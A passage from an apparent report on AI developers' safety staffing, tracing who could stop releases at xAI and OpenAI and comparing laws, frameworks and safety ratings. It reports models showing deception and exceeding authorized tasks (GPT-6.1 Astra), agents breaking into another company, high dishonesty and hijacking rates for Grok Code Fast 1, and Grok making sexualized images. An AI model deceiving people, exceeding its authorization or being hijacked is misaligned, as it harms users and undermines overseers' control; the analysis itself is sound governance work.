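Outsiders can't tell who is right. The three admit to much of the conduct, including the contacts with outsiders and the opened email, but dispute that it broke any rule. OpenAI calls its policies clear, but Korbak and colleagues wrote that the company was working out its policies for the Hugging Face investigation as it went along. Both could be true if OpenAI had clear general rules on secrecy but hadn't decided how they applied to METR. The company had good reason to control who saw the details of an attack by its own models, and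 the three had an obvious interest in presenting their conduct as normal.

For dispersed safety work, the effect on the people who stayed matters most. Such work depends on employees who tell other teams bad news, sometimes going over their own manager's head. The letter warned that former colleagues had become afraid to speak, though this was a judgment from outside. If it is right, the damage may be greater where safety work is dispersed, because an engineer with a worry has no separate safety team to take it to.

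Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to spell out how employees may work with outside safety organizations, a request that would be sensible even if the dismissals were justified. They also asked it to keep Sam Altman's September 12 promise to give independent evaluators lasting access like that of employees. Evaluators with such access could do part of the third line's job, provided they also knew what they could report and to whom.

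### Telling dispersed work from missing work

When a developer says that its safety work is spread across teams, an assessor should ask who is responsible for each task. Naming "the research team" is not enough, because everyone on that team can assume that somebody else ran the biology tests. In its denial, OpenAI partly met this standard by listing three areas and naming Jain as the person above them, but it did not name the three leads. The allegations about Jimmy Ba at xAI suggest that a name alone is insufficient, so the assessor should also ask what the named person did for the last release.

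The named people also need time that their managers can't take back, especially in the month before a launch, when the tests matter most. The dates and names on the test reports are a good check on whether they had it. If most of the reports are dated after the release, or the same two people wrote them all at the weekend, the safety work was an afterthought. The engineers also need guaranteed computing power.

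Someone has to see all the results together, including those from alignment tests, early enough to act on them. An assessor can ask this person for the summary that went to the decision-maker before the last release. If no such document exists, each team probably judged its own results and assumed the other teams' results were fine. A memo written before the launch, even a short and rough one, is better evidence of a timely joint review than a polished system card published two weeks after it.

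Finally, an engineer who finds something alarming needs a route to someone who can stop the release. The route should bypass the engineer's own manager, and the release should wait until the engineer gets an answer. According to OpenAI's summary of its Preparedness Framework, the company's Safety Advisory Group can recommend further tests or stronger protections, but it only advises. If Devin Kim's account of his firing is true, an engineer at xAI would have needed courage to use such a route, even if one existed.

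Musk's reply in February 2026 included none of this evidence. Given that omission and the former employees' accounts, most of xAI's safety work was more likely missing than spread across teams. The company could still have shown otherwise with a page listing names, test dates and one release that an engineer had delayed.

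## Tracing who could have stopped a release

An assessor can check a developer's account of its safety work against one real decision to release a model. The assessor asks who tested the model, who saw the results, who could object, who decided, and what the company published and when.

### How to trace a release

The launch date and the system card's date are the easiest place to start, because both are public. If a company publishes its test results on launch day, it must have tested the model beforehand. A card that appears weeks later may describe tests run after the launch, or safeguards that the first users didn't have.

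The assessor should then find out which version of the model each test covered, because a good result for one version is weak evidence about another. Developers often keep training a model until shortly before launch, and they can change its standing instructions, called the system prompt, at any time afterward.

An objection can stop a release only if it reaches, before the launch, someone with the power to stop it. Many employees can send their manager a worried message, so a useful record includes who received the message, when, and what that person did about it.

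The decision is usually the hardest part to trace. The executive who announces a launch may have approved it without reading anything, and someone more junior may have decided the outcome weeks earlier by refusing to build a safeguard. If the evidence doesn't show who decided, the entry should be "unknown", with the name of somebody who would know.

### Grok 4, July 2025

xAI presented Grok 4 on July 9, 2025, and Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025) reported that users could have it immediately. It came without a system card. The day before, an earlier version of Grok had praised Hitler on X and called itself "MechaHitler".

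Researchers at two competitors soon complained publicly. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist working at OpenAI, called the situation "completely irresponsible" and said it was unclear whether xAI had done any safety training. Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the launch "reckless". He conceded that Google and OpenAI had problems of their own with safety reports, but wrote that they "at least do something, anything" to test a model before release and document the findings. Anyone could confirm that the card was missing, but Marks was guessing when he claimed that xAI did no such testing.

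Dan Hendrycks, then xAI's outside safety adviser, wrote on X that it was "false" that the company had not done "dangerous capability evals" (Al-Sibai, *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified by Elon Musk's "Reckless" and "Completely Irresponsible" Grok Scandal*). Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, noted that Hendrycks gave no details of the results. He doesn't name the testers or say that testing finished before July 9 in either article. xAI didn't answer Nolan's questions about whether a system card existed.

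Devin Kim's lawsuit gives Hendrycks some support. According to *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026), filed by Kim's lawyers at Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight, Kim proposed "stronger bio-risk evaluations" for the model in about July 2025, which suggests that there were already some.

xAI published its test results on August 20, six weeks after the launch, in the *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025). With safeguards removed, the web version scored 71% on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, compared with 22.1% for human experts. The version for business customers scored 47% at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, compared with 38.4% for experts. xAI called biology "the area of highest concern". With safeguards on, the model answered at most 1% of harmful requests, but it complied with 14% of the harmful tasks in a test of multi-step work. xAI concluded that the overall risk was low.

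The card doesn't date the tests, and xAI wrote that it covered the versions "now available" to customers, meaning those of August. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a September 2025 post from the watchdog blog AI Lab Watch, describes the July version as having "no meaningful safety guardrails". About a week after the card came out, the model still answered a request for detailed procedures for making sarin, a nerve agent, but it stopped soon afterward. The harmful requests in xAI's test all showed clear criminal intent, which may be why the company's results looked so much better than the blogger's.

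The biology scores were probably about as high in July, because they measure what the model knows. If xAI ran those tests before the launch, it released Grok 4 with little protection against misuse despite having evidence that the model beat experts at virology troubleshooting. In that case, either the results never reached the person who decided on the release, or that person went ahead anyway. But xAI could also have run the tests in the week after the launch. Hendrycks's statement would still be true, but nobody would have had results to act on before the release.

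The card originally named one outside tester, the UK government's AI Security Institute. According to the AI Lab Watch post, xAI removed the name on August 21 or 22 without announcing the change or updating the date on the card. xAI kept the claim that outside testing had found the model less capable at hacking than a human professional. Its reason for removing the name is unknown.

Only Kim's account of the decision is available. He alleges that Jimmy Ba, the cofounder who supervised him, resisted guardrails for Grok 4 against the advice of Kim and others. According to the complaint, Ba also dismissed warnings about flaws in the model from Kim, Hendrycks and others at various times. Kim was not yet on the safety team, which he joined full-time after the Hitler posts. If Kim is right, the objections reached Ba but went no higher. Musk announced the model and could surely have delayed it,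 but Kim doesn't allege that Musk knew about the argument over guardrails before the launch.

Users also noticed that Grok 4 searched for Musk's opinions before answering some political questions. xAI then changed the system prompt. Testing the model on a few dozen political questions before the launch would probably have revealed these searches.

### The coding model, August 2025

On the same day as Grok 4's card, xAI (2025) published its *Risk Management Framework*, which required a dishonesty rate below 50% on the MASK test before a model could be deployed. Six days later, xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) reported a rate of 71.9% for a new programming model, which xAI still released.

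About a month later, The Information reported that xAI had broken its safety policy. AI Lab Watch had already pointed out the breach, which two of xAI's own documents are enough to establish. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, accused xAI of breaking the policy and "trying to do so quietly". That is about half right, because xAI published the embarrassing number but didn't also give the limit.

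xAI gave two reasons for thinking the release was safe. The model was weaker than Grok 4 in biology, chemistry and hacking, and the company didn't expect people to use it widely as a general assistant. It also thought its own safety training might have raised the dishonesty rate, by teaching the model to answer anything that didn't clearly show bad intent. These are reasonable things to discuss before granting an exception. But the limit, as AI Lab Watch quotes it, has no exception for weaker models or for programming. The best defense is probably the framework's introduction, which describes thresholds that xAI "may utilize". A reader who takes that wording seriously would have to conclude that xAI had never really promised to keep to the limit.

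Exceeding the limit probably didn't make the model much more dangerous. In one MASK question, the model plays a marketing assistant for a zoo, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. A model that plays along with its instructions counts as lying, which is very different from plotting against its developer. xAI may have set the limit at 50% because its current model, Grok 4, had scored 43% and would pass.

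Another result in the card looks more worrying for a programming tool, because programming agents read files written by strangers and can run commands. In a test of hijacking, in which an attacker tries to divert the model from its task, the attacks succeeded 26.9% of the time, compared with 2% for Grok 4. Neither of the two deployment limits that AI Lab Watch quotes from the framework covers hijacking.

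*Grok Code Fast 1*, the model's page in Microsoft's cloud catalog, describes Microsoft's own evaluation of the model. Microsoft found it less safe than other models it sold in the same way, and required customers to use its content filters and safety instructions. Microsoft had no say over what xAI released, but it could set conditions for its own customers.

It is again unclear who decided on the release. Kim alleges that in about August 2025 Ba misrepresented a model called "Grok Code 1" to avoid safety tests required in the European Union. The name and date suggest that this was Grok Code Fast 1. Kim also alleges that Ba said he would rather release an unsafe model than one that performed poorly. According to the complaint, Musk "ultimately had to intervene". Kim doesn't explain what Musk did, so Musk may have ordered the tests, delayed the launch or only settled an argument. The allegation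 suggests that Musk could overrule Ba on a release and sometimes did.

The testers did their part here, since they produced a bad result and the company published it at about the time of the launch instead of six weeks late. But there is no sign that anyone had to decide whether to release the model in light of that result. When he reposted his article, Stein-Perlman wrote that xAI had not replied to the criticism of its framework by mid-September.

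Microsoft's *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning* lists the next model's dishonesty rate as 47% when it reasons before answering and 63% when it doesn't. xAI could count the result as a pass or a failure, depending on which setting it chose.

### What an objection could achieve at xAI

Kim's firing is the best-documented safety dispute inside xAI, and it shows the outside adviser, Hendrycks, trying to use his influence. According to the complaint, Kim and Hendrycks began studying in June 2025 whether Grok discriminated between racial groups and was politically biased. Kim sent a written report to the legal department in August and presented his findings to Hendrycks, the safety team and eventually Musk.

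On Friday, September 12, Musk told Kim that he had asked Ba to name a single rubric xAI used to evaluate its models, and that Ba couldn't. If that is true, one of the people with the most power over releases didn't know what the tests measured. On Monday evening Ba told Kim that the safety project was "not working out" and that they should part ways.

Kim called Hendrycks and put him on the line. Hendrycks said there was no basis for the firing. Ba then had Kim end the call and told Kim he was fired. Hendrycks argued with Ba again that night, without success. Kim also wrote to Musk asking for his job back, and Musk didn't respond.

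In this account, Hendrycks was actively involved in safety work. He worked on a safety project with an employee, saw its results and had been hearing Kim's worries about biological weapons since January. But he couldn't save that employee's job, so it is hard to imagine that he could have stopped a model's release. He could only try to persuade Ba or go to Musk. It isn't known whether he went to Musk about the firing.

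All this comes from Kim, who now works with Hendrycks and has reason to present him favorably. Still, Ba was in the room and can contradict the story under oath if it is wrong.

### Grok's image editing, December 2025 to January 2026

The danger was already known when xAI put its image-editing tools into X in December 2025. Kim says that a year earlier, after the release of Grok's image generator, he complained to Hendrycks and Ba that safety work had too little support. In June 2025 a post on X about Grok's treatment of photos of real women drew more than 27 million views. Someone who worked on the image generator told Siddiqui and colleagues that users had often asked Grok to "undress" people since the spring, and estimated that it complied about 90% of the time.

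Safety teams at X repeatedly warned management, in meetings and messages, that the tools could produce illegal sexual images of children or celebrities. They also had trouble finding out which xAI team to approach. X's filters were little help because they looked for child abuse images by comparing uploads with a database of known ones, which didn't include newly edited pictures.

People who understood the risk objected, and managers heard them. There is no public record of which manager approved the launch despite the warnings, or of any tests xAI ran beforehand. Musk had been urging staff to increase "user active seconds", the time people spent talking to Grok. That doesn't prove he approved the editing feature, but anyone who wanted to delay it would have been arguing against the owner's push to increase that time.

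xAI had technical means to limit the damage. Salvaggio (2026), in *Why Musk is Culpable in Grok's Undressing Disaster*, points out that Grok already marked images as unsuitable for work and hid them behind a click. The company could have used the same detector to block them, though it would have missed some. Salvaggio also found a line in the public system prompt telling Grok that "teenage" or "girl" did not necessarily mean underage. Somebody wrote that line, and a reviewer responsible for child safety would probably have questioned it.

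The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that studies online abuse, estimated that Grok made 3 million sexualized images from December 29 through January 8, and that 23,000 of them appeared to show children. It took a random sample of 20,000 images from the roughly 4.6 million that Grok produced on X in those 11 days. About 65% of the sampled images were sexualized, including 101 in which the sexualized person appeared to be a child. Applying those proportions to all 4.6 million images gives the two estimates.

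Eleven days contain 11 × 24 × 60 × 60 = 950,400 seconds, so 23,000 such images is an average of one about every 41 seconds.

The figure for children is based on only 101 images, so chance alone could make it about a fifth too high or too low. That gives a range of 19,000 to 28,000 images, or one every 34 to 50 seconds. The center counted people in underwear or swimwear as "sexualized" and didn't examine users' requests, so the 3 million can't all count as images of real people undressed without consent. Another analysis, which Salvaggio cites, put undressing images at about 6,700 an hour. Over 11 days that would be nearly 1.8 million, which makes the center's larger and broader figure believable.

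xAI first answered the press with the words "legacy media lies". X's safety account then warned that anyone who used Grok to make illegal material would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. X also spoke of "isolated cases" and said it had fixed a failure in its safeguards, according to Knobloch, in *Media report*, but the images kept coming. The center's estimate is hard to square with isolated cases.

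Musk said he was "not aware of any naked underage images" and blamed occasional "adversarial hacking" of Grok's instructions. The center had counted sexualized pictures of children, including clothed ones, so his denial doesn't quite address its finding. xAI limited image generation to paying accounts, and X later announced that it would block revealing images of real people wherever such images were illegal. The Post found that American users could still make them in the Grok app. The company introduced the restrictions within weeks once it wanted them, so it could probably have had them ready before the launch.

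X's safety staff gave an accurate warning. The role of xAI's own safety team is unknown. It may not have considered photos edited to undress people its responsibility, and xAI was losing senior safety leaders that month.

### GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026

In late September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. According to The Wall Street Journal, the model showed more deception and had trouble staying within the tasks people had authorized.

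At least three of the five questions have partial answers here. Somebody ran alignment tests before the release, the head of safety knew the results, and the company had standards that a model could fail. It isn't clear who made the final decision. The Safety Advisory Group, the company's leadership or the board's Safety and Security Committee might have been decisive, or Jain might simply have persuaded Mia Glaese, the executive above her, that the model wasn't ready.

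The safety staff's contribution is clearer here than in any of the xAI cases, because without their tests OpenAI would have had no stated reason to hold the model back. But this was a fairly easy case for them, because a model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is also a bad product, and OpenAI had been dealing since July with the consequences of agents that broke into another company. A model that was very pleasant to use but gave slightly too much help with biology would have been a harder test of whether safety staff can stop a release that everyone else wants.

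Staff can also keep using a model after its release is shelved, and it isn't known whether OpenAI's staff kept working with this one. It is also unclear whether GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November, is a repaired version of it or mostly a different model. OpenAI allows for risk assessment throughout a model's life, including during development, so there should be internal documents that answer both questions.

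### Comparing the four cases

The three xAI releases became well known because something had gone wrong, and GPT-6.1 Astra because OpenAI held it back. Choosing cases this way exaggerates the difference between the companies. xAI may have delayed models without telling anyone, and OpenAI has released models it later regretted. A fairer comparison would take, say, every major release by both companies in one year.

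The three xAI cases also aren't independent evidence. They happened within six months at one company, under one owner, and in two of them nearly all the information about who decided comes from the same former employee, Kim. If a court found Kim unreliable, the remaining evidence would be a late system card, a broken limit and the warnings at X.

One well-documented release, such as the deployment of a model that scored 71.9% against a limit of 50%, can disprove a company's claim that its limits decide what it deploys. Four cases can't show how often such things happen, or whether xAI would have acted differently with 30 safety researchers instead of three. In the image case, more researchers might only have produced more warnings for management to ignore. For Grok 4, they might have helped by having the biology results and the filters ready in July.

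xAI has since changed its practice, at least on paper. In xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), from April, the company wrote that it gave outside evaluators an early version of the model to test, mainly for catastrophic risks. An assessor could ask xAI when those evaluators reported back, which of its executives read the report, and whether the launch would have waited if they had asked for another week.

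## Checking staffing against the law and the company's own framework

The European Union, California and New York require large frontier developers to write down how they manage severe risks and to make somebody responsible for certain tasks, but they don't require any frontier developer to have a safety team. California can fine a developer for not doing what it wrote. That gives companies a legal reason to promise little, and xAI's safety framework contains few firm promises.

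### What the laws and voluntary codes require

The European Union comes closest to requiring safety staff. Its AI Act obliges developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning harm on a very large scale. The details about staffing are in the safety and security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. The code is voluntary, but signatories can use it to show that they comply with the Act. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta declined to sign any of the code, so it has to show compliance some other way.

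According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, a company that signs the code has to assign and document responsibility for systemic risk at every level. Someone has to own the risks, a member of management has to support and monitor the work, and someone such as the head of internal audit has to check that the process is adequate. A board committee or another independent body oversees all of this. The structure is roughly the three lines of defense model with board oversight. The code also bars the manager who monitors the risks from running research or product development. Mia Glaese oversees both research and safety at OpenAI, so she couldn't fill that role, though OpenAI could give it to someone else.

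The people with these responsibilities should get "appropriate" staff, money, computing power and information. The code sets no numbers for these, so a developer with three safety staff could argue that three are enough. A regulator who disagreed would need evidence, such as a list of tests that nobody had time to run. Companies also have to promote a healthy risk culture. The code's examples include letting employees challenge decisions, protecting them from retaliation, and giving risk assessors enough independence to be objective.

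California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, mainly requires disclosure. A large developer must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how it reviews test results and safeguards before it releases a model or uses one extensively inside the company. The framework must also describe the company's "internal governance practices" for making sure this happens. In principle, a company that assigns this work to two part-time employees could comply by truthfully saying so.

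The company must then do what its framework describes. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) notes that California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. SB 53 also imposes duties that someone has to carry out. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and large ones must run an anonymous channel for employees' concerns and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

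SB 53 protects "covered" employees from retaliation if they report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. These are employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. This part of the law may therefore protect very few people at a developer with almost no safety staff, and an ordinary engineer who finds a problem might not qualify. Elon Musk's statement that everyone's job at xAI is safety could help such an engineer there in court. Devin Kim lost his job at xAI more than three months before SB 53 took effect, so he has to rely on other laws.

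Since its 2026 amendments, New York's RAISE Act has used nearly the same wording about governance as California's law. Under the New York act, developers will have only 72 hours to report a safety incident, which could be hard for a company without someone on call. Illinois's SB 315 also uses much of California's wording, and adds an annual audit by an independent third party.

Sixteen companies, including xAI, signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They agreed to assign "roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources" to safety and to publish frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025. xAI published a draft that month and promised a revised version within three months, but took about six. The French developer Mistral also signed, but had no public framework when the Future of Life Institute checked in 2026. Mistral broke its promise but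 probably did not break California's law, because it appears to be too small for the law's framework rule to apply.

The most direct call for a safety team is in a voluntary Chinese pledge that DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba have signed. Companies that sign it agree to appoint a leader responsible for AI safety and set up "specialized teams" to assess risks.

The table shows how these rules stood in December 2026.

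| Rules | Who has to follow them | Start | Enforcer | Highest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its code of practice | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, normally those that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train | August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 | European Commission, through its AI Office | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
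| California's SB 53 | Developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train; the framework rule covers those with revenue above $500 million | January 1, 2026 | State attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers, by nearly the same definition | January 1, 2027 | State attorney general, with a new office in the financial regulator | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |
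| Seoul commitments | Companies that signed | May 2024 | Nobody | None |

Only the European fine is big enough for a large company to notice. For a developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue, 3% is $600 million, or 600 times California's maximum for one violation. But the fine applies only to breaches of the Act, so the Commission would have to show that thin staffing had left a company unable to assess or reduce its risks. Developers also have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the European market before August 2025 into compliance. This grace period covers Grok 4 but not the models xAI released afterward.

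### xAI's framework

xAI replaced its August 2025 framework with one dated December 30, two days before SB 53 took effect. In the new document, xAI (2025) states that it complies with the California law. Anyone relying on it should first check for a newer version, because xAI plans to keep revising it.

In the short governance section of its framework, xAI designates "risk owners", who have to reduce the risks assigned to them and watch for critical incidents. The company doesn't give their names, job titles or number, or say whom they report to. The risk owners also periodically audit whether xAI follows the framework, so they check their own work. xAI doesn't mention a safety team or an outside safety adviser.

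xAI's framework doesn't give any person the authority to stop a system. xAI writes that "we may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if letting it run would "materially and unjustifiably" raise the chance of a catastrophe, but doesn't identify who would decide. The provision concerns systems that are already running, and nothing in the document supports a risk owner who wants to hold back an unreleased model.

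xAI sets only two numerical limits for releasing a model. It must answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions on an internal biology and chemistry test, and its dishonesty rate on MASK must be below one in two. The framework lists several other tests, including WMDP and a set of 40 hacking challenges, but sets no limit for any of them. Reviews before a release take the results into account, in some unspecified way. xAI also reserves the right to release a model when the expected benefits outweigh the risks that a particular test has identified.

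That exception matters for a case like Grok Code Fast 1, the programming model that xAI released despite its MASK score. If xAI did the same today, California's attorney general could argue that it had broken its own framework. xAI would answer that a programming tool is a special "type of release" whose benefits outweigh one bad score. That answer would have some support, because the framework doesn't require anyone to approve an exception or record the reasons for it.

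The Future of Life Institute criticized xAI in July 2026 because "no procedure connects threshold breaches to deployment decisions", which left the thresholds "effectively non-binding". It also found no defined decision-maker and no advisory, audit or oversight body. The institute was grading xAI's August 2025 framework, although the December version had been out for months. Its finding about audits is slightly out of date because xAI now has periodic audits, though only the risk owners conduct them. The main criticism still applies because the December framework doesn't require xAI to take any specific action when a model fails a test.

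It is unclear whether xAI's few sentences about unnamed risk owners satisfy SB 53, because the law asks for a detailed description of governance and they are not very detailed. An attorney general would probably have a better case against the missing detail than against the missing safety team. In its public documents, xAI also falls well short of the four roles in the European code, but it may have given the AI Office a longer, unpublished document.

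The framework is also relevant to two arguments about how many safety staff xAI needs. In it, xAI writes that managing AI risk presents "unique challenges" compared with fields such as aerospace engineering, yet about six weeks later Musk defended xAI's lack of a safety department by pointing to SpaceX. xAI also claims that its models "naturally tend to refuse malicious requests" even without safety-specific training data. If that were reliably true, a small team might be enough for safety training, but Grok 4 carried out some harmful multi-step tasks even with its safeguards on.

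xAI also relies on the public to help find problems. It describes Grok's presence on X as a way to observe risks and respond quickly. On the date of the framework, Grok was already flooding X with sexualized images. Those images mostly fall outside the catastrophic risks that SB 53 covers. But they are a fair test of whether xAI could respond rapidly to something happening in full public view, and it took the company weeks to bring in serious restrictions.

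### Comparison with Anthropic's framework

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy covers all these points in more detail. According to the Future of Life Institute's description of the April 2026 version, a Responsible Scaling Officer carries out the policy, approves decisions to develop or release models, and monitors whether the work has enough resources. The chief executive makes the final judgment on whether a risk assessment is good enough. Both must then share the decision and the report it is based on with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company.

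Someone checking how Anthropic approved a release would therefore know to look for the officer's approval and the chief executive's decision, but it isn't clear whom they would ask at xAI.

About once a year, Anthropic has a third party check whether it followed the main procedures in its Responsible Scaling Policy. This is much better than an audit by the people responsible for the risks, though the reviewers don't judge whether the models were safe. Employees can report violations anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to an executive who doesn't report to the officer. Complaints about the officer go to a board member.

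Anthropic's framework doesn't give its safety staff a veto, however. The chief executive makes the final decision in ordinary cases, and it is unclear whether the trust can block it. The company has also dropped its earlier promise to pause unilaterally if it couldn't meet its safety requirements. It may now justify going ahead partly by comparing its risks with those of competitors. If that comparison is a major part of the justification, the board and the trust must both approve.

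A detailed framework also doesn't reliably indicate how many safety staff a company has. Meta's framework makes its Chief AI Officer responsible for approving each release and for giving the director of alignment and risk enough people and computing power. Google DeepMind's framework doesn't identify who decides on a release, but the company appears to have several times as many safety researchers as Meta.

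### Scores for written governance

Stelling and five colleagues, working at the nonprofit SaferAI, measured such differences more systematically. They compared the frameworks of twelve developers with 65 weighted criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. For each company and criterion, they recorded a score, any relevant quotations, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

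Overall scores ranged from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, a Canadian developer, with a median of 18%. The median for governance was 20%, but a company that matched the highest-scoring company on each governance criterion would score 75%, a larger gap than in any other part of the frameworks. This is somewhat encouraging, because a company can appoint a risk officer or hire an auditor without waiting for new research.

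Anthropic scored 75% on having an executive whose main job is risk. Microsoft, Cohere and the Emirati company G42 each got 25% for mentioning a similar role. The other eight companies, including xAI, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, scored zero. Seven of the twelve also scored zero on internal audit. The paper is from 2025, so its scores are very unlikely to reflect xAI's framework of December 30, but xAI would presumably still get a zero for the risk officer.

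Stelling and colleagues scored whether a company had made a commitment, not how well it would work or whether the company kept it. A company could therefore raise its governance score quickly by writing a few good paragraphs. In California, it could then be fined if it didn't follow them. Stelling and colleagues also found that most developers use phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development. Under SB 53, this wording is an easy way for developers to protect themselves legally.

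### What SpaceX told investors

Buying SpaceX shares in 2026 also meant investing in xAI. On May 19, a group of nonprofits published a letter warning investors that xAI carried "unpriced risks", WIRED reported. The main signatory was Guidelight AI Standards, a new organization founded by Steven Adler and Page Hedley, who used to work on safety research and policy at OpenAI. Encode AI, The Midas Project, and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology also signed.

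The letter asked SpaceX to tell investors whether xAI would keep developing frontier models, which was unclear because SpaceX had just agreed to sell much of its computing capacity to Anthropic. If xAI planned to continue, the signatories wanted it to publish a safety and governance plan. They also complained that it hadn't kept up with other developers in describing how it would prevent cyberattacks. xAI's framework supports this complaint. Against cyberattacks, the company relied on training its models to refuse plainly criminal requests, because outside tests had found the models less capable than human professionals. It was still working on more specific safeguards.

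According to WIRED, the letter cited The Washington Post for the claim that xAI had "two or three" safety staff as of January. The Post had given that figure for most of 2025, so the date in the letter may be wrong. Hedley, a campaigner, called xAI's practices the worst among frontier developers "nearly across the board". The letter was his organization's first public action. The signatories acknowledged some progress, including a wider agreement that let the US government test xAI's models before release.

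SpaceX and xAI did not immediately respond to WIRED. SpaceX filed its prospectus publicly the next day (Fortune, *SpaceX has finally filed its IPO prospectus*, 2026), so the letter is very unlikely to have influenced that first version.

SpaceX warned in an amended version that AI laws, including those of the EU, California and New York, could raise its costs and "delay or halt deployment of new systems". It said Grok's "Spicy" image mode and "Unhinged" voice mode carried heightened risks, such as "potential nonconsensual or exploitative imagery". It also disclosed investigations in several countries into sexualized images, an Irish inquiry into Grok's use of personal data, and an American one into how companies test chatbots that act as companions to children.

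These frank warnings show that SpaceX knew about the problem, but companies write such warnings partly to protect themselves against shareholder lawsuits. SpaceX's warnings cover what regulators and courts might do to the company, but not how many people at xAI were trying to prevent the harm.

SpaceX listed its shares on June 12 and raised $75 billion. Four days later SOC Investment Group, a shareholder group, complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, that SpaceX had left out important facts about xAI. One omission, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026), was the departure of xAI's cofounders after SpaceX bought the company in February. Jimmy Ba, who had led safety as well as research, was among them. American securities law forbids omissions that make a prospectus materially misleading,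 but it doesn't specifically require a company to count its safety staff. The complaint would have to show that these departures mattered to investors.

### A checklist for breaches

A developer with too few safety staff can get into legal trouble under laws that aren't about staffing. 凤凰网's *SpaceX上市前被起诉* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch article, reports that Kim argues in a lawsuit that xAI's disregard for safety may have broken laws on consumer protection, unfair business practices, the internet, and weapons and explosives.

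xAI's clearest broken promises are the late framework and the release of Grok Code Fast 1, both from before SB 53 took effect. Its tiny safety team did not in itself break any of the rules above, except perhaps the promises of adequate resources that xAI made in Seoul and by signing the European code.

The table separates the two kinds of breach. A practice with "no" in both columns may still be a bad idea.

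| What the assessor finds | Breach of law? | Breach of the company's own promise? |
|---|---|---|
| The developer has no separate safety team | No | Only if it promised to have one |
| Its outside adviser never sees test results | No | Only if it promised the adviser access |
| It is a large developer with no published framework | Yes in California; in New York from January 2027 | Yes, if it signed the Seoul commitments |
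| Its safety staff lack the time or computing power to run the tests | Possibly in the EU, if it can't assess its risks properly | Yes, if it signed the EU code or the Seoul commitments |
| Every manager who monitors risk also runs research or products | Not by itself | Yes, if it signed the EU code |
| It released a model that exceeded its own limit, and no exception applied | Probably in California, since January 2026 | Yes |
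| It released such a model under an exception for expected benefits | Probably not | Probably not, but ask who approved the exception |
| It falsely stated that it follows its framework | Yes in California, if it is a large developer and had no reasonable basis for the statement | Yes |
| It fired a safety employee for reporting a catastrophic danger | Yes in California, since January 2026; older whistleblower laws may cover earlier cases | Yes, if it promised protection from retaliation, as xAI has |
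| It didn't answer a nonprofit's survey about its staff | No | No |

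## Testing whether thin safety staffing leads to worse results

A developer with three safety staff can comply with nearly every rule on AI safety. That is more worrying if developers with few safety staff get worse results. They probably do somewhat worse, but the evidence is weak and some of it suggests the opposite.

The best evidence would come from a study of a few dozen developers that all counted their safety staff the same way, in which testers measured results without knowing the counts. Failing that, a researcher could follow one developer as its safety staff grew or shrank. Nobody appears to have done either for AI, so an assessor has to rely on ratings, tests of models, incident reports and studies of other industries.

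### The AI Safety Index

The broadest rating is the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index. For the July 2026 edition, the institute gathered evidence on nine companies and sorted it into 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance, and information sharing. Seven outside reviewers gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew about. They graded against an absolute standard, but each reviewer decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute converted the letters to numbers, from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+, averaged them within each domain, and then averaged the six domain scores.

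The table sets the results beside the staff counts discussed earlier. Those counts cover different kinds of work and mostly date from 2025.

| Developer | Overall score | Overall grade | Grade for current harms | Safety staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | 40 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ (C in some places) | C | 15, or about 200 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | 30 |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D- | 5 |
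| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | C- | "10+" |
| Alibaba | 0.87 | D- | C- | Unknown |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | F | 3 or 4 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D- | Unknown |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | Unknown |

Six of these companies have both a score and a count, and ranking them by either gives nearly the same order. With the lower figure for OpenAI, the rank correlation is 0.89, where 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relationship. A match at least this close would happen by chance only about once in 60 tries.

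But the correlation would drop to 0.18 if DeepSeek turned out to have 50 safety staff. Most of the match also comes from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind being at the top of both lists. Anything else those three have in common would predict the scores about as well. For instance, their chief executives all signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction. A chief executive who worries about extinction will probably hire safety researchers, but will probably also publish test results and let outsiders test the models, which might be why the company scores well.

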